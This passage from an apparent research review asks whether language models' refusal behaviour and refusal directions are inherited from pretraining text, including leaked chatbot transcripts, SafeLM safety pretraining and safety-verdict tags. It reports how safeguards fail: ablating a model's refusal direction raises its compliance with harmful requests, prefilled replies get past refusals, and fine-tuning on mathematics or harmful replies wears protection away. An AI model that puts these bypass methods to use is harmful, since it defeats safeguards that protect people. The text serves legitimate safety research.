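The third row matters most for safety, because a new refusal direction could still depend on an old harm signal. Labunets's comparison of OLMo 2 snapshots doesn't settle this, because it also covers only the refusal direction, not its inputs. The closest evidence on the harm signal is the exploratory OLMo study, in which harm directions from late pretraining had modest effects on the finished chat model. Repeating the interchange test with those earlier directions would show how much of the harm signal behind OLMo-3's refusals existed before refusal training.

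## What in pretraining could supply the inherited parts

If parts of the refusal direction come from the base model, the base model must have learned them from its pretraining text. There are three plausible sources. One is ordinary human writing, in which people condemn things, warn each other and say no. Another is the output of chatbots, which people have been copying onto the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The third is text that developers add to the pretraining data on purpose, such as example conversations or lessons about safety.

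### What each source predicts

Human writing could supply harm recognition, because predicting the next word of a crime report or a poison label requires some idea of what hurts people. Dialogue in novels and arguments on forums could also supply a general way of declining. But human writing probably contains few exchanges in which an otherwise helpful assistant refuses a request for bomb instructions, while chatbot transcripts do contain such refusals, worded in stock phrases.

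Pretraining text also includes writing about AI systems, which could teach a model how an assistant is expected to behave. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tice and others, who added positive discussion of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text and found that the resulting model took far fewer misaligned actions.

| Source | Base models trained on text from before November 2022 | Base models trained on later text |
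|---|---|---|
| Human writing | Harm recognition, and some refusals in human wording | Much the same |
| Leaked chatbot transcripts | No effect | More refusals, in chatbot wording, as the share of recent web text grows |
| Text added by developers | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer, and may change suddenly from one version to the next |

Pythia and LLaMA 1 sometimes refused although their pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so leaked chatbot transcripts can't be the only source of refusals. Their refusals were often blunt or confused, which fits human writing. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues asked the base version of Olmo-3-7B how to commit a massacre, it refused in all eight attempts. The reply they print is written the way chatbots write, beginning with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" and going on to offer other help.

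It is hard to estimate from this contrast how much the transcripts add, because newer base models also differ from older ones in size, in the amount of training text and in how developers filtered it. The second and third sources also overlap, since developers often use chat models to write the text they add.

### What developers have disclosed

Alibaba said in its Qwen2 technical report that it had mixed instruction data into pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models. It has not released the data, so outsiders can't count the refusals in it. Galichin and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained conversations. If Qwen 1.5 0.5B's did too, that would help explain why its refusal directions worked in both its base and chat versions, but nobody has tested this.

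The Allen Institute for AI has released the training data for Olmo-3, so researchers can examine it. Wang and colleagues found documents with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI" in both the main pretraining data and the mid-training data, a smaller mixture that the model is trained on afterwards. The mid-training data also includes instruction examples and nearly 150,000 reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' models, such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini.

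They then tried to link the base model's replies to these documents. For each activation they sampled from a reply, they found the ten most similar activations in a reference set drawn from the training data. When they made the reply open with "I'm sorry", more of these matches came from refusal documents than when the model generated its own opening. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because they took the reference activations at the refusal phrases themselves. Wang and colleagues say that such similarity doesn't show which documents caused the behaviour.

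For reasoning, the researchers did establish a cause. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and trained the model again. When replies started with "Chicken", accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 2.4% before the change to 37.2% after it, because the word had taken over the role of "Okay" in opening careful reasoning. The study didn't include an equivalent edit for refusals, which would be very informative.

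In the same experiment, opening a reply with "okay" still triggered reasoning even though the word had disappeared from mid-training, probably because the model had learned the association in earlier pretraining. Removing refusals from only the last part of the data might therefore leave a model's refusals intact. To isolate the effect of chatbot transcripts, researchers would have to remove them from the whole corpus and pretrain again. The pretraining experiments described next all changed something else.

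### Refusals and moral lessons in SafeLM

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added safety text to the pretraining data. They gave web pages a harm score from 0 to 5 and had a chat model rewrite harmful pages as safe explanations of the same subject. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They used these dialogues to make articles with a moral lesson. They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe text, at 5% of token positions. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

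When given the beginnings of harmful texts to continue, an ordinary base model produced harmful continuations in 44% of cases and the safety-pretrained one in 11%. Pretraining alone can therefore make a model much less likely to produce harmful text. But a model can avoid a harmful continuation without refusing, for example by writing something educational.

The separate effects are clearer in a second test. Maini and colleagues gave models the same post-training, including safety data, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to wear refusals away. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply:

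| Pretraining text | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points, and text without refusals also helped. Each kind of text was added on top of the previous ones, so the order may affect how much each appears to help. Adding the tags and a decoding method that steers away from text likely to be followed by a tag lowered attack success to about 8%. Using the tags only in post-training left it at about 30%.

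The second row matters most for the question of origin. Removing harmful text from pretraining made the model less safe, as one would expect if ordinary descriptions of harm help a model recognise it. The difference was a modest five points, but an overlapping group found something similar in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models on safe text first and introduced the rewritten pages, dialogues and lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

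Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful web text using the finished model's activations. The improvement was slight without the warning tags and larger with them. The same scoring scheme supplied the classifier's labels and decided which pages got tags, so the larger improvement partly reflects how well the model had learned to predict tags.

The models that best separated harmful from harmless content did not behave most safely. Under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when safety text was introduced after 20% or 60% of the tokens. Starting earlier worked best only with the decoding method that uses the tags. Here too, recognising harm and acting on it seem to be separate, in models whose developers controlled the pretraining text. However, models that started earlier were also trained on more safety text in total, so they differed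 in more than timing.

### Safety verdicts between passages

Li and colleagues instead added safety labels to the pretraining text. They split each document into passages of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. After each passage they inserted its label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, between markers like those that enclose a model's reasoning. After an "Unsafe" label they also inserted the end-of-document token. The model therefore learned to label the text it had just read or written, and to stop if the label was "Unsafe".

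They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and, before any post-training, tested them on the completion prompts from the SafeLM work. Attack success was 9.89% for an ordinary base model, 2.92% for one trained with verdicts, and 1.01% when each verdict came with a short hint about how one passage leads to the next. Maini and colleagues measured 44% for their ordinary model, far above the 9.89% here, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

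A model that begins a harmful text, labels it unsafe and stops would also do well on this test, so these falls don't mean that the base model learned to refuse. Li and colleagues' model did this after post-training, when an attacker supplied the first few characters of a reply about breaking into cars. It wrote one more muddled line, labelled the text unsafe and stopped.

Whether the effect lasts depends on what follows. This table gives the share of harmful requests that got a compliant reply when the attacker wrote the reply's opening:

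| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pretraining** | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| **Pretraining with verdicts** | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining didn't help the model resist this attack unless post-training used them too. With verdicts in both, the model resisted better than with verdicts in post-training alone, so pretraining had supplied something that post-training with verdicts could build on. A comparison of base and chat models could easily miss this contribution, because it has little effect until later training builds on it.

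Later fine-tuning had a similar result. When Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the new data and started each reply with the marker that opens a verdict, attack success was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful replies. Without both measures, attack success was 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out both, so the protection doesn't survive fine-tuning by a determined user. The researchers removed the two measures together, so it isn't clear whether the model had lost the ability to judge its text or only needed the marker to start judging.

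Li and colleagues also report a result that complicates any filtering experiment. They trained a model with 135 million parameters on statements about which drugs cause which effects in a small, invented medical world. They removed every statement that runs from a dangerous effect back to a drug that causes it, but kept those that run from drug to effect. The model could still name drugs for causing harm in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the opening of its reply, because it had inferred the reverse links from the remaining statements. Similarly, a model pretrained without any assistant refusals might still produce some by combining human refusals with descriptions of helpful assistants. This would show that transcripts of assistant refusals aren't necessary, but not how much they contribute when they are present.

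### The refusal direction across pretraining runs

Another way to study where the refusal direction comes from is to repeat the pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used three base models with a billion parameters each, pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. They ran the same safety post-training on each base model four separate times, changing only the order of the examples, and computed a refusal direction in each of the twelve resulting models.

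Refusal directions from the same base model had an average cosine of 0.947, which squares to a share of about 90%. Between different pretraining runs the average was −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. Separately trained networks don't share axes, so these near-zero cosines don't mean that each model learned a different way of refusing.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues looked for the rotation that best lines up one model's activations with another's. If *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the two models' activations at the same token of the same instruction, measured from each model's average, the rotation *Q* minimises

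|*Qx*₁ − *y*₁|² + |*Qx*₂ − *y*₂|² + |*Qx*₃ − *y*₃|² + …

A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it can't build a refusal direction that the first model lacked. The researchers ablated the rotated direction in the second model and measured the effect as

*T* = (rise in non-refusals with the rotated direction) / (rise with the model's own direction)

In one model, ablating its own direction raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 23.4% to 95.4%. The borrowed direction, after rotation, had a *T* of 0.787, so ablating it raised the share to about 80%. *T* averaged 0.90 across the twelve models, and eleven met the preset criteria of a *T* that was at least 0.5 and well above a control. *T* was close to zero without rotation and averaged 0.04 with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts.

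A refusal direction carries over between runs once the models' axes are aligned. Chang and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it the second model's own direction. Some rotated directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with any refusal direction they found in the target model, yet worked as well as the target's own. Others with a cosine above 0.9 had less effect.

The result suggests that how refusal is positioned relative to a model's other representations depends more on the training data than on chance differences between training runs. But these models shared both their pretraining data and their safety training, and either could explain the result. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, whose role a model learns mainly in post-training. Without those tokens, the alignment between versions of one base model fell from above 0.9 to between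 0.12 and 0.30. This suggests that the alignment came from post-training, at least for those models.

The high cosine between refusal directions trained from the same base model is also inconclusive. The base model may already have had a direction for refusal, or training that starts from the same weights and uses the same examples in a different order may arrive at nearly the same new direction each time. A useful test would be to fit the rotation between the base models before any safety training, then check whether it maps one model's later refusal directions onto another's.

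### What the label "base model" leaves open

Pretraining text can include material written to teach refusal. In the clearest case, SafeLM, the developers wrote refusal dialogues and pretrained the base model on them. Comparing the base model with its chat version could therefore class a refusal component as inherited, even though deliberate safety training put it there.

Olmo-3 is a less obvious case because its base model had already been trained on reasoning traces from post-trained models. When Wang and colleagues started its reply to the massacre question with a blank line and "Okay", the model continued by describing what "the user" was asking and calling the question serious and illegal, much as a reasoning model would. Reblitz-Richardson's late snapshots also come from after mid-training, so even a strong precursor of the refusal direction in them might have come from another company's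 chat model.

The evidence that ordinary text supplies the inherited parts is stronger for harm recognition than for refusal in an assistant's voice. Arditi and colleagues could detect something like harm in base models without any dialogue format, and removing harmful pages from pretraining made models less safe. Pythia is the best model for studying whether refusal execution was learned from human writing, because its corpus is public and predates ChatGPT. For Olmo-3, researchers could compute the direction before and after mid-training, using a dialogue format that elicits refusals. A component that appeared only after mid-training would count as inherited under the usual definition, even though it would have come largely from text that chat models wrote or that developers chose.
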